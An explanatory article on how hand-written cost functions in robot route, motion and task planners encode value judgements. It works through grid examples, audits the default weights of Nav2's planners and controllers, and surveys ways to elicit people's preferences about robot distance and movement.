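# Hand-written cost functions in robot planning as a hidden specification of values

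## How a planner turns costs into behaviour

A robot planner is a program that works out what a robot should do before the robot does it, such as which way to drive to the kitchen, how to swing an arm round a lamp, or in what order to open a cupboard, take out a cup and shut the door. Each of these jobs has many solutions, so the planner needs a rule for choosing among them. That rule is usually a cost function, which gives each possible plan a number that the planner makes as small as it can. An engineer typically writes the function by hand, using quantities such as path length, duration, motor effort and distance from obstacles. By choosing those quantities and their weights, the engineer also settles matters that look less technical, such as whether the robot squeezes behind somebody's chair to save two seconds.

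### The parts of a planning problem

A state describes everything the planner tracks at one moment. It may be the robot's position on a floor plan, the angles of an arm's joints, or a list of facts such as "the cup is in the cupboard". An action takes the robot from one state to another, and a plan is a sequence of actions meant to end at a goal. In *A criterion*, a section of a textbook on planning algorithms, LaValle (2020) separates feasibility (reaching the goal at all) from optimality (reaching it in the best way by some measure). Cost functions belong to optimality, and LaValle warns that in many applications even formulating the right measure is hard.

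The standard form of a cost adds up a charge for each step. LaValle's *Discrete Optimal Planning* (2020) compares it to a taxi meter:

L = l(x₁, u₁) + l(x₂, u₂) + … + l(x_K, u_K) + l_F(x_F)

Here x_k is the state at step k, u_k is the action the robot takes there, l is the cost of that step, and l_F is a cost on the state where the plan ends. If every step has a cost of 0, all plans that reach the goal are equally good. If every step has a cost of 1, the planner looks for the plan with the fewest steps. The final cost is 0 at the goal and infinite everywhere else, so the planner rejects any plan that doesn't end at the goal. This is a simple case of a constraint, a condition that every plan must meet, whatever the cost. Much of the AI literature uses a reward function instead, which reverses the sign so that the planner seeks the largest total rather than the smallest.

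The charges normally come from features. A feature is one measurable property of a plan, such as its length or its closest distance to a person, and a weight is the number that multiplies the feature in the cost:

cost = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one feature the planner will give up to gain a unit of the other. *CoBRA* (2022), a benchmark for comparing robots and their motions, includes a cost equal to mechanical energy in joules plus 0.2 times the execution time in seconds. A planner that minimises this cost will use up to 0.2 joules more to finish a second sooner.

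### Three kinds of planner

A robot that drives across a floor often plans on a costmap, a grid of the floor in which each cell holds a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. The oldest planning method still in wide use is Dijkstra's algorithm. As LaValle explains in *Dijkstra's algorithm* (2020), it keeps a queue of the places it has reached, sorted by the lowest known cost of reaching each one from the start. It takes the lowest-cost place off the queue, calculates the cost of reaching each neighbour through it, and lowers the neighbour's entry if the new route is better. Once a place has come off the queue, there is no lower-cost route to it.

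A* adds an estimate of the remaining cost, which steers the search towards the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, proved that A* still finds the lowest-cost path if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. Their example was a road map, with the straight-line distance to the destination as the estimate. Macenski, Booker and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Aware Kinematically Feasible Planning for Mobile and Surface Robotics*, note that commercial mobile robots often still rely on these two methods. Their own planner, built on A*, runs on thousands of robots.

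In a simple example, a robot starts in the top left cell of a six-cell grid and has to reach the top right. It can move up, down, left or right, and the number in each cell it enters is added to the cost of its path.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | start | 1 | 1 (goal) |
| Bottom row | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going straight across costs 1 + 1 = 2 and going round through the bottom row costs 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the robot drives straight across. Now suppose somebody likes to sit and read beside the top middle cell, and the engineer raises that cell's cost to 5. Dijkstra's algorithm begins with the start at 0 and reaches the top middle at 5 and the bottom left at 1. It removes the bottom left from the queue and reaches the bottom middle at 2. From there it reaches the bottom right at 3. It also finds a second way into the top middle, at 2 + 5 = 7, which it discards because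 5 is lower. From the bottom right it reaches the goal at 4. The goal now has the lowest cost in the queue, so the search stops. The robot goes round the reader at a cost of 4, because going straight across would cost 6.

The two routes tie when the reader's cell has a cost of 3. Below 3, the robot drives past the reader's knees, and above 3, it goes around. The way around is two cells longer, so an engineer who adds a surcharge of more than 2 to the reader's cell is treating the reader's peace as worth more than two cells of extra driving, though the engineer may never have thought of it in those terms.

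A grid is no use for an arm with six or seven joints, because the number of possible positions is far too large. Trajectory optimisation starts from a complete trajectory, meaning a path together with its timing, and adjusts it in small steps that lower the cost. *CHOMP*, a method from 2009, has two terms. The obstacle term measures the cost of being near things. The smoothness term adds up squared derivatives of the motion, such as velocity and acceleration, and generally does not depend on the surroundings. According to the survey *Motion planning in high-dimensional spaces* (2018), the arm accumulates the same obstacle cost however fast it passes. Moving fast therefore adds no more cost beside a person's face than in empty air. That is probably harmless in a fenced factory cell, but less so at a kitchen table.

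Planners for arms that work beside people add further terms. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) combines five, with weights fixed in advance, including a distance term that pushes the arm away from the person and a visibility term that draws it back towards them. Even a rule that sounds absolute may be one more term in the sum. For carrying liquids, *Industrial Robot Motion Planning with GPUs* (Abuelsamen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a soft cost rather than a strict constraint to hold the gripper at a fixed angle, so the planner balances keeping that angle against avoiding obstacles.

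Task planning works at a coarser level, over actions such as "open cupboard" or "pick up cup". Each action has preconditions (the gripper must be empty), effects (the gripper now holds the cup) and a cost, and the planner searches for a low-cost sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In *Anticipate & Act* (2025), where a household robot plans for several chores together, the cost of an action is the time the robot needs for it. In *UniPlan* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the cost of travel depends on the route, but manipulation actions have a constant cost, so running a tap costs the same at any time of day. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (2024) assigns a cost of 20 units to picking an object up and 20 to putting it down. In another of its test environments, where blocks stand in the robot's way, the cost is 200 units for each block moved plus the distance driven. The robot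 will therefore take a detour of up to 200 units to avoid moving one more block.

### Why distance, time and effort became the usual terms

Nearly all of these cost functions include length, time and effort, with effort usually measured as energy or a proxy for it. *Improved adaptive wind driven optimization algorithm for real-time path planning* (2025) still scores a path by a weighted sum of its length, its avoidance of obstacles and its turning. There are good reasons for using such terms, though they have little to do with the people around the robot.

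A robot can measure distance, time and energy using its wheels, clock and battery. LaValle (2020), in *Decision Theory Under Scrutiny*, contrasts these quantities, for which numbers come naturally, with the relative rewards for washing dishes and sweeping the floor. People disagree about those rewards, and the same person may change their mind from one day to the next, so LaValle advises consulting the client carefully. Where even energy is awkward to measure, a planner can use a proxy. *RLSS* (2023), a planner for groups of robots, estimates energy from squared derivatives of the motion.

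These quantities also add up along a path, which Dijkstra's algorithm and A* require. Annoyance may well not add up this way, since the third pass behind someone's chair can be worse than the first two together. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) treats additive rewards as a separate assumption about preferences, and as only one of several possible structures. Under a weaker assumption, each step can also multiply the rewards that come after it.

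Planning software makes additive costs easier to write than other kinds. The *Optimization Objectives Tutorial* for OMPL, an open-source library of motion planners, shows how to write a clearance cost summed along the path in only a few lines of code. The library also includes a ready-made objective that counts only the closest approach to an obstacle. But a programmer who writes that kind of cost from scratch has to supply new rules for combining and comparing costs, because the planner must take a minimum instead of adding as it normally would.

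The need for fast search also favours distance as a cost. The straight-line distance to the goal is quick to compute and never longer than the real path, so A* can safely use it to estimate the remaining cost. According to OMPL's documentation, this estimate is unsuitable for an objective based on closest approach, because distance to the goal doesn't correlate with clearance. An estimate of zero would be safe, but A* would then explore much as Dijkstra's algorithm does, without guidance towards the goal.

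The robot's operator also pays for distance, time and effort. Abuelsamen and colleagues worked on industrial pick-and-place tasks and report measures that matter in a factory. Each cycle took about 3.1 seconds, against 9.9 with the older planner, and peak jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was lower. In a factory, whoever benefits from the saved time also owns the cell in which the arm moves. In a home, the robot may save one person time while disturbing someone else.

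The people who built these methods knew all this. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael said that assigning costs realistically was beyond the scope of their discussion, but that the investigator's first responsibility was to make sure the model represented the problem adequately.

### Value judgements or tuning knobs

A planner needs some way to settle trade-offs. Without weights, plans that gain on one criterion by losing on another are incomparable, and there may be a continuum of them with none better than the rest, as LaValle's *Multiobjective optimization* (2020) illustrates. A weighted sum makes these plans comparable by fixing an exchange rate between every pair of features, whether or not its author ever worked out the rates. LaValle adds in *Scalarization* (2020) that once the criteria have been combined, there is no easy way to determine what the alternatives were.

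This is why a cost function can be said to contain value judgements. If one feature is the robot's travel time and another is its closeness to people, the ratio of their weights determines how much waiting by one person counts as equal to a given amount of another person's discomfort. Anything the function leaves out has a weight of zero. A planner that minimises only path length will take wet wheels across one pale rug, or ten, to shorten the path by a centimetre.

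*Foundations of Computational Agents*, an AI textbook, describes an example in route planning for cars. A system that gives every driver the quickest route will send traffic off a congested main road and into the side streets until those are congested too. A few drivers save a few minutes and many more people bear the effects, because the cost function has no term for anyone except the driver. People who rely on such a system can seldom notice this. *Ethics2vec* (2025) argues that the user of an automatic agent typically does not know how its design trades one cost against another.

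Working out the rates takes some arithmetic even when the weights are public. The example in OMPL's tutorial gives path length a weight of 10 and clearance a weight of 1, but it adds up the reciprocal of clearance along the path, so the planner does not trade length for clearance at 10 to 1. If distances are in metres, each metre of path costs 10 plus one divided by the clearance, which is 11 at one metre from the nearest obstacle and 20 at ten centimetres. The planner will accept up to 1.8 metres of path with one metre of clearance to avoid one metre of path with ten centimetres.

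An engineer may well find this analysis overwrought and see the weights as tuning knobs. You set them, watch the robot, and adjust them until the motion is acceptable. Much practice does work this way. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) say that a common technique is to take a weighted sum and then carefully adapt the weights. In *Constructing a utility function* (2020), LaValle describes trial and error as the usual route, and adds that in the vast majority of applications people write cost functions without regard to the theory that connects costs with preferences.

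Some weights seem to have nothing to do with anybody's values. When Abuelsamen and colleagues varied the weight on gripper position between 2,000 and 50,000, they judged the settings largely by planning time and recommended 12,000 to 25,000. It would be odd to read 25,000 as a measure of how much anyone cares where a gripper ends up. The six-cell grid also gives the engineer some support, since 1.5 and 2.9 in the reader's cell produce the same route. The engineer can say that any judgement lies in deciding that the motion looks all right, and that the number is only a means of getting there.

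The difficulty with this defence is that the robot keeps using the number after the engineer has stopped checking its behaviour. In the six-cell room, the robot goes round the reader whether the weight on the reader's cell is 4 or 6. In a room where the way round is two cells longer, it drives past the reader with a weight of 4 but still goes round with a weight of 6. The weight therefore determines the robot's behaviour in the second room, although the engineer approved that behaviour only in the first. The objection is stronger for default values, which are used in rooms their author will never see.

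The disagreement is at least partly empirical. One could take several sets of weights that all give smooth, collision-free motion and try them on the people who would live with the robot. If the weights are only tuning parameters, those people should be nearly indifferent between the sets or agree on the best one. If the weights carry values, the person in the reading chair and the person waiting for tea should rank the sets differently, and still do so a month later. One could also use the same weights in new rooms and see what goes wrong. Poor tuning should cause jitter, dithering or slow planning, which anybody would call a fault, while a misplaced value should produce smooth, efficient motion that someone objects to.

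Asking engineers is an easy way to gather evidence about whether a planner's weights express value judgements. Someone could work out how a finished planner trades one cost against another and show the rate to the engineer who wrote it in ordinary units, such as seconds of delay per centimetre of distance from a seated person. If the engineer can show that the rate never affects a route in practice, they have a good case that the weight is only a tuning parameter. If they see the rate and change it, they had probably written down a judgement without meaning to.

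## Reading the values in a planner already in use

Before anyone can show an engineer what a planner trades for what, someone has to get the rate out of the software. The weights usually sit in several files, in units that mean little outside the project, and the program may rescale them before it uses them. An audit can go in four steps:

1. List the terms. Find every program that chooses between motions, and write down each feature that its cost counts. A robot that drives usually has at least two such programs, one for the route and one for the steering.
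2. Read the weights. Take them from the configuration that the robot actually loads, and check in the code how the program uses them.
3. Turn the weights into exchange rates. Pick a unit that everyone in the building understands, such as metres of extra driving, and express the other terms in it.
4. List what has no term. Think of something a person in the room would care about, imagine two plans that differ only in that respect, and compare their costs. If the costs are equal, the planner gives that thing a weight of zero.

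Nav2 is convenient to practise on because its code, documentation and default settings are all public. It is the open-source navigation software for ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot programs). Its standard route planner is Smac Planner, an A*-based planner by Macenski and colleagues that more than 50 organisations use in warehouses, in research, outdoors and on water. Nav2 also contains other route planners, so an auditor should first check which one the robot loads.

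### The price of a route

Smac Planner charges for each step of a route as follows:

C = d × (1 + a × c / c_max)

Here d is the length of the step, c is the number in the costmap cell, c_max is the highest such number, and a is the weight. The basic formula therefore counts only distance and whatever the costmap contains.

In the Jazzy release, Nav2's code divides the cell's cost by a c_max of 252, the highest cost of a cell the robot can drive through. Cells can also hold 253 or 254, but those values mark places where the robot would hit something. With a = 2, which Macenski and colleagues used in their experiments, a metre through the highest-cost passable cells counts as three metres of free floor, so the planner will lengthen a route by up to two metres to avoid it.

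A given robot may not use a = 2. Nav2's documentation page *Smac 2D Planner* lists 2.0 as the default, but in the Kilted and Jazzy releases, *smac_planner_2d.cpp* sets the weight to 1.0 if the configuration has no entry for it. With a weight of 1.0, the highest-cost metre counts as two metres, so the planner will add at most one metre to the route to avoid it. The example configuration in the documentation sets the weight to 2.0. Two robots with the same software can therefore differ by a factor of two in how far they will detour, if one engineer copied the example and the other left the line out. ROS 2 has a command that prints the value a running program is using, and an auditor should trust that value over the documentation or the source file.

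The documentation also gives reasons for choosing one value over another. A larger weight keeps the robot closer to the middle of an aisle but makes planning slightly slower, and the maintainers call 1.0 reasonable for an engineer who wants speed. An engineer who follows that advice also halves the weight the robot's planner gives to staying away from people, and the page includes no warning about this.

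### The price of being close

The weight a only matters where the costmap holds something above zero. Most of those numbers come from the inflation layer, the part of Nav2 that spreads a cost outwards from each obstacle. Marder-Eppstein and Lu, in *inflation_layer.hpp*, compute it from the distance between the cell and the obstacle. The obstacle's own cell gets 254. Any cell within the robot's inscribed radius (the radius of the largest circle that fits inside its outline) gets 253. Further out, the cost falls exponentially:

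c = 252 × exp(−k × (distance − inscribed radius))

The code then drops the decimals from the cost. The cost falls at a rate set by the decay factor k and stops at the inflation radius. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* gives defaults of 10 for the decay factor and 0.55 m for the radius.

A robot with an inscribed radius of 0.20 m whose centre passes 0.50 m from an obstacle leaves a gap of 30 cm. The cell cost is 252 × exp(−3), or 12 after rounding down. With a = 2, this adds 2 × 12 / 252, or roughly 10%, to the cost of each metre driven at that distance. The robot will therefore take a detour of up to about 19 cm to avoid driving two metres that close to the obstacle.

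The example configuration in Nav2's *Costmap 2D* keeps the radius of 0.55 m but sets the decay factor to 1 instead of 10. This changes the price of closeness a great deal, as the figures for the same robot with a = 2 show:

| Centre of robot to obstacle | Gap | Surcharge per metre, decay factor 10 (default) | Surcharge per metre, decay factor 1 (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 10 cm | 73% | 181% |
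| 0.40 m | 20 cm | 27% | 163% |
| 0.50 m | 30 cm | 10% | 148% |
| 0.55 m | 35 cm | 6% | 140% |
| 0.60 m | 40 cm | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the robot can either drive for two metres behind a row of dining chairs, 0.50 m from them, or take a route round the table that is one metre longer and clear of everything. With the default setting it drives behind the chairs, because it would accept only 19 cm of extra distance to avoid them, whereas with the example configuration it would accept almost three metres and so goes round. The parameter's name, `cost_scaling_factor`, makes it easy to set wrongly, because an engineer who raises it expecting to increase the cost of passing close to obstacles will lower that cost instead.

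Neither configuration applies a penalty beyond 0.55 m, so the planner treats a gap of 40 cm the same as a gap of three metres and will take the smaller one to save a centimetre of driving. In the example configuration, the penalty also drops from 140% to zero within one cell, which is hard to defend as a description of anyone's comfort.

The default costmap does not distinguish people from furniture. It has three layers: the fixed map, the obstacles that the sensors detect, and the inflation around both. A laser scanner near the floor registers a seated person as a few small obstacles at shin height, and the inflation layer puts the same numbers around them as around a table leg. The penalty for passing 30 cm from somebody's knees is therefore the same 10% as for passing 30 cm from the table. The costmap has a layer for people only if an engineer decides to add one, with cost terms like those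 researchers have designed for this purpose.

It is fair to judge Nav2 by its defaults because many users don't seem to replace them with something better. Nav2's *Tuning Guide* says that many of the configurations its maintainers see don't use the inflation layer as intended, because users inflate a small radius around the walls and leave the rest of the floor at zero. The guide recommends a gentle slope of cost across the whole width of halls and aisles, but says very few users set one up. This is an impression, not a survey, though the maintainers see a lot of configuration files. The defaults also date back to the predecessor of ROS 2, for which the ROS Wiki's *Inflation Costmap Plugin* lists the same 0.55 and 10.0.

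People give navigation reasons for changing the numbers. The maintainers want paths that stay in the middle of a space and cope better with moving obstacles nearby. In a forum post, *TurtleBot4 Navigation Tuning Result*, a user describes raising the radius from 0.35 m to 1.25 m and lowering the decay factor from 4.0 to 1.25, after which the robot planned paths farther from walls and objects at its side distracted it less often. For the robot in the table, with a = 2, that change would raise the surcharge at 0.50 m from zero to 137%. A person sitting there would probably welcome the change, but it wasn't made for their comfort, and a later engineer with a different navigation problem could just as easily reverse it.

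Smac's Hybrid-A* planner, for vehicles that steer like cars, has more terms that an auditor can compare directly with closeness. Nav2's *Smac Hybrid-A\* Planner* lists a closeness weight of 2.0, a multiplier of 1.2 for any motion that isn't straight, and a multiplier of 2.0 for reversing, which applies only if the engineer selects a motion model that allows it. A curved metre over open floor therefore costs 20% more than a straight one. For a robot with an inscribed radius of 0.20 m and the default inflation, a straight metre with a 23 cm gap to somebody's chair also costs 20% more. Macenski and colleagues recommended a turning penalty of only 2% to 5% for smooth, reliable paths. Raising it to 20% is a decision about the vehicle's motion, but it also reduces how much the planner will turn to leave somebody more room.

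### Keeping to one side

People in corridors usually keep to one side, and a newer Nav2 layer can encode that custom in two parameters. *Asymmetric Inflation Layer Parameters* lists one decay factor for obstacles on the left of the planned path and another for obstacles on the right. Both default to 4.0, so the robot favors neither side until someone sets them to different values. The documentation's example lowers the left factor to 1.0 and leaves the right at 4.0. The cost of being near obstacles then fades more slowly on the left, so the planner moves the robot to the right.

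The size of the effect depends on how the layer combines costs from the two sides. If it uses the same exponential as the ordinary inflation layer and each cell keeps the higher of the two costs, the lowest-cost path down a corridor leaves a gap on the left four times as wide as the gap on the right. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, the robot with the 0.20 m radius would leave 1.6 m on its left and 0.4 m on its right.

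This works well when two robots meet, or when a robot meets a walker who keeps to the same side. It works less well for somebody on a bench along the right-hand wall, who gets a quarter of the space that a person opposite would get. An auditor should record which side the configuration favours and who tends to sit or stand there. Within 1.5 m of the goal, the layer treats both sides the same to prevent the robot from oscillating as it arrives.

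### How the controller follows the route

The route planner hands its path to a controller, which has its own cost function and sets the robot's speed and steering many times a second. In March 2024, according to the *Navigation Working Group Meeting Minutes*, the developers made a controller called MPPI (model predictive path integral) the default in the package that starts Nav2. MPPI makes about a thousand random variations of its previous plan and simulates each one for 56 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 2.8 seconds. Small scoring functions called critics then add up a cost for each variation. The controller blends the variations into one command, giving more weight to those with lower costs.

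The main weights in Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller* are these, next to the values in the example configuration on the same page:

| What the critic charges for | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Being on the brink of a collision | 300 | 300 |
| Straying from the planned path | 10 | 14 |
| Falling short of progress along the path | 5 | 5 |
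| Driving backwards | 5 | 5 |
| Closeness to obstacles | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Distance from the goal at which the closeness charge stops | 0.50 m | 1.0 m |

The collision cost works almost as a constraint because it is so large that no gain in progress or alignment could plausibly outweigh it. Nav2 also checks the chosen trajectory for collisions over the next two seconds before the robot follows it. The ordinary preferences are all below the collision cost, and a reader going down the column might conclude that staying clear of obstacles matters about three quarters as much as making progress.

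The critics' weights can't be compared directly, because the critics measure different things. Nav2 divides the closeness weight by 254 because it multiplies costmap values that run into the hundreds. The effective weight is 0.015 per unit of cell cost. A trajectory that stays 0.50 m from an obstacle, in cells with a cost of 12, incurs a penalty of 0.18. At 0.30 m, where the cells have a cost of 92, the penalty is 1.38.

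To turn these into an exchange rate, the auditor has to find out how each critic averages over a trajectory. If the closeness and alignment critics both take the mean, and alignment counts metres away from the path, then at the default alignment weight of 10 the controller would move up to 1.8 cm off its path to avoid the 0.18 penalty for passing 30 cm from a chair. To avoid a 10 cm gap, it would move about 14 cm. With the example's alignment weight of 14, the figures are 1.3 cm and 10 cm. On these assumptions the controller mostly keeps to the distance the route planner chose, so an engineer who wants to give people more room should start with the costmap.

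If obstacles occupy more than 7% of the path (5% in the example), the controller drops the alignment critic so that the robot can go around them. A person who steps into the path therefore gets more consideration than one who was already sitting beside it.

The table of weights doesn't show how the planner treats speed near obstacles. The points on a trajectory are equally spaced in time, so a robot that starts beside a chair and drives off quickly has fewer points near the chair than one that leaves slowly. If the closeness term affects speed at all, it favours going faster. None of the critics penalises speed near a person. An engineer can use a speed filter to lower the speed limit in parts of the map, and another of Nav2's controllers slows down near obstacles, but MPPI's default weights do neither.

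### The last half metre

The bottom row of the table matters most when the robot's task is to approach a person. Within 0.50 m of the goal, MPPI stops applying the preference for clearance. The documentation gives a sensible reason for this. A goal is often right beside an obstacle, and a robot that kept being pushed away from the obstacle would have trouble settling at the goal.

Suppose the robot is delivering a cup of tea to a spot beside a person's chair. The clearance preference stops applying just as the robot comes within reach of the person. The penalties for collision and near-collision still apply, so the robot shouldn't touch them, but a trajectory that passes 8 cm from their feet gets no higher a cost than one that stays half a metre away. In the example configuration, the preference is off for the last metre.

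Several other preferences end at about the same point. The penalties for straying from the path and for driving backwards both stop at 0.50 m, and the progress penalty has already stopped at 1.4 m. The main remaining penalties are for being away from the goal and for facing the wrong way. The robot may shuffle forwards and backwards beside the chair until it faces the right way, and its cost function does not penalize the shuffling.

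Shortening the distance at which the clearance penalty stops would help, but it might bring the dithering back. The planner could also use different settings for docks and for people, though the robot would then have to know which kind of goal it has. Changing the weights cannot move the goal, however. If a programmer has placed it 40 cm from the armchair, the robot will come to 40 cm, within the tolerance. For visits to people, an auditor should treat the goal position as one more number in the cost function and ask who chose it.

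### What Nav2 has no price for

The fourth step of the audit, finding what the cost function ignores, goes quickly once the terms are known. Replacing the person in the armchair with a floor lamp whose base gives the same sensor readings leaves the cost of every route unchanged. The cost also doesn't depend on whether the person is awake or asleep, how many times the robot has already passed that hour, or whether it passes behind or in front of them at the same distance. Nor does it depend on whether the robot is carrying medicine or an empty plate, although most people would put up with more disturbance for the medicine.

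The planner serves the person who sent the robot better than the people it passes. The sender wants it to arrive soon, and the route planner penalizes every metre travelled while the controller has a critic for progress. Only the closeness term protects a passer-by, and it applies equally to furniture and has no effect beyond 0.55 m.

Some of the gaps are easy to fill with existing Nav2 features. An operator can draw zones on the map, for example around a bed or a favourite chair, that raise or lower the cost of driving there or close the area completely. The zone doesn't follow a person who moves to the sofa, so this works better for beds than for chairs. Other gaps, such as the number of earlier visits, would need a new feature.

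### When a task planner has no stated metric

Unlike route planners, which have a visible formula, a task planner may run with no stated preference and still systematically choose some plans over others. Many task planners read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the actions, with their preconditions and effects, and a second gives the starting facts and the goal. An optional line in the second file, called the metric, names the quantity to minimise.

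Without a metric, what a plan minimises depends on the planner and its search settings. Fast Downward, a widely used open-source planner, gives each action a cost of 1, so its optimal search finds the plan with the fewest actions. A planner that handles durations will often minimise the finish time instead, and one that stops at the first plan it finds minimises nothing. The audit therefore has to cover the planner and its settings as well as the files.

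Counting actions is less neutral than it sounds, because the count depends on how the author happened to divide up the task. Suppose a robot carrying a tray comes to a closed door. It can put the tray down, open the door and pick the tray up again, which is three actions, or it can ask somebody to open the door, which is one. If each action counts as 1, the robot asks every time, even if the person has to get up from the other end of the room. If the author had written a single action called "open door while carrying something", the two plans would tie.

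To state a preference, the author adds a running total called `total-cost`, which starts at zero, and has each action increase it:

```
(:action ask-to-open
  :parameters (?p - person ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (closed ?d) (within-earshot ?p ?d))
  :effect (and (open ?d) (not (closed ?d))
               (increase (total-cost) (ask-cost ?p ?d))))
```

The problem file then needs the line `(:metric minimize (total-cost))`, along with a value of `ask-cost` for each person and door. A natural first choice is the robot's own time. Say that it takes 28 seconds to deal with the tray and the door by itself, 10 seconds to get help from somebody beside the door, and 35 seconds to get help from somebody across the room, because the robot has to wait for them to walk over. The choice of metric then changes the plan:

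| What the planner minimises | Ask for help | Do it alone | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 1 | 3 | Ask |
| Robot's seconds, person beside the door | 10 | 28 | Ask |
| Robot's seconds, person across the room | 35 | 28 | Do it alone |
| Robot's seconds plus 30 per request, person beside the door | 40 | 28 | Do it alone |

When the planner minimizes the robot's time, the robot doesn't interrupt the person across the room, only because waiting for them takes too long, though this may look like consideration. Whoever sits nearest the door gets all the requests because they answer fastest. The last row adds a penalty for each interruption, equal to 30 seconds of the robot's time. Any penalty above 18 seconds would have changed the plan for the person beside the door.

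The standard form of these action costs also limits what an author can express. Each cost must be a non-negative number, either fixed or looked up from the action's parameters, such as the person and the door. It can't depend directly on what happened earlier in the plan, so the tenth request of the afternoon costs the same as the first unless the author writes separate actions for first and later requests and tracks which apply.

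If the author gives every action a cost but forgets the metric line, Fast Downward ignores the costs and counts actions instead. If the metric is there but one action lacks an `increase`, that action has a cost of zero. For example, if the author sets costs for driving, lifting and opening, then later adds `ask-to-open` without one, the robot will ask for help at every door where somebody is within earshot. The plans will be valid and the reported total will be low, so the mistake is easy to miss in the output. It is easier to find by checking that each action has a cost.

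## Finding out what users want and writing cost terms for it

An engineer who discovers that a planner assigns people the same cost as furniture, or assigns no cost to asking for help, has to choose a better number. The right number depends on how much people mind, which the engineer can't look up in a configuration file. A bad guess can cause problems for years. *Contextualized Robot Navigation* (Lu, 2014) describes a long-term study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of a hospital delivery robot. In some settings, the robot bumped into people and left them anxious and feeling "disrespected", and the problems persisted for up to three years.

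Seven wishes come up often in work on robot movement, and an engineer can write a cost term for each of them:

| What people want | A feature the cost can count | Does the shortest or fastest plan conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough distance | Closeness to a person, summed along the path | Often, because the shortest way past a chair is the closest one |
| A suitable speed | Total time, or speed while near a person | Sometimes, but some people want a faster robot |
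| A comfortable direction of approach | Angle between the way a person faces and the robot's approach | Yes, if the person faces the door |
| Passing on the customary side | A charge for passing on the other side | Slightly, by a few centimetres of path |
| Smooth motion | Squared acceleration or jerk | The fastest plan does |
| Predictable motion | Changes of heading and speed | Yes in a corridor, where the shortest path runs down the middle |
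| A fair share of the work | Difference between the person's effort and the robot's | It depends on whose time the plan counts |

### How to ask about a movement

Most people can say which of several handovers they liked best, even if they couldn't say how many seconds of waiting a gentler one is worth to them. Researchers therefore often ask for rankings, which *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes as intuitive and effective for non-experts. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), participants ranked the ways a robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the gestures a small robot called Blossom used to express happiness, sadness and anger. Pilot participants had asked for a way to refer back to motions they had already seen, so the designers added a box for that to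 the interface. An engineer running an informal comparison should also give people a way to refer back to earlier motions, or people will mostly judge the last two they remember.

Where people see the motion may also matter. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* compares a flat screen with virtual reality for collecting navigation preferences, because a screen lacks depth. A real chair and a real robot are probably better than either for finding out whether 40 cm is too close.

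### Keeping a distance

The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones. Intimate space reaches to about 0.45 m, personal space to 1.2 m and social space to 3.6 m. Robot designers often borrow these figures. Nav2's default penalty, which ends at a gap of 0.35 m for the robot in the earlier examples, doesn't cover the whole intimate zone. People feel more comfortable the farther away a robot passes, but a robot passing behind them bothers them more than one passing in front, so the space they want clear isn't a circle.

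Many cost terms for distance use a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the person. Union College's *Proxemics with humans* describes an alternative in which each of Hall's zones has a fixed cost, which the designers chose in advance from their own observations. The paper at least states where its costs came from, whereas Lu found little or no discussion in earlier work of how researchers had arrived at their parameters.

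These parameters need care, because a Gaussian can produce surprising routes. Lu writes the cost of a cell as

f = A × exp(−r² / 2σ²)

where r is the distance from the person, A is the height of the hump and σ is its spread. Every cell also costs a constant P, which represents the distance driven. Suppose a person stands on the straight line between a distant start and a distant goal, and the robot can move only up, down, left or right. If the robot swings out by y cells, it pays 2 × P × y for the sideways driving. In return it saves roughly

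√(2π) × σ × A × (1 − exp(−y² / 2σ²))

by crossing the hump farther from its peak. When P/A is below about 0.57, the lowest-cost path swings out by at least 1.6σ. When P/A is higher, the lowest-cost path goes straight through the hump, and only the ban on collisions keeps the robot off the person's feet.

Lu's example has a height of 98 and a spread of 100 cells. With P at 55, the formula gives a path that swings out by about 160 cells. With P at 56, the robot doesn't swing out, and Lu notes that no value of P gives a path in between. An engineer who raises P in small steps will see the gap shrink a little each time and then suddenly drop to zero.

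For the same reason, the spread determines the smallest detour the robot can make. With a σ of 0.5 m, the robot either stays at least 0.8 m from the person's centre or makes no allowance for their comfort. For a clearance of half a metre, the engineer needs a σ of about 0.3 m. A planner that also allows diagonal moves has different thresholds, so the engineer has to check them for the planner in use.

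Walls also limited how far Lu's robot could move aside. It was 67 cm wide and drove in a corridor about 1.5 m wide, which left it about 0.4 m to either side of the middle. In that space, widening the hump from a σ of 0.4 m to 2 m cuts the reduction in cost from moving aside by about three quarters, because the wider hump is almost as high beside the wall as in the middle. Lu observed that once the hump was large enough, the robot went back to driving straight towards the person.

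### Choosing a side and being predictable

For the corridor, Lu replaced the hump with a cost that sloped across the whole width. If a person was on the left, the cost fell in a straight line from 140 at the left wall to 20 at the right wall. The robot then moved over much earlier, which gave the person more time to see which side it would take. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) also treats timing as important. It studies a delivery robot in residential hallways and reports that the distance at which a robot reacts to a person strongly affects the encounter, whereas most methods concentrate on the few metres of personal space.

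A robot that moves 0.4 m aside over two metres of corridor drives only about 4 cm farther, plus another 4 cm if it returns to the middle. A planner that minimises length will still avoid this small detour and keep the robot in the middle until a collision is close. In one of Lu's runs with the standard planner, this brought the walker, who averaged 0.88 m/s, almost to a stop. In a run with the sloping cost, the robot and the walker both moved aside early, and the walker averaged 1.18 m/s.

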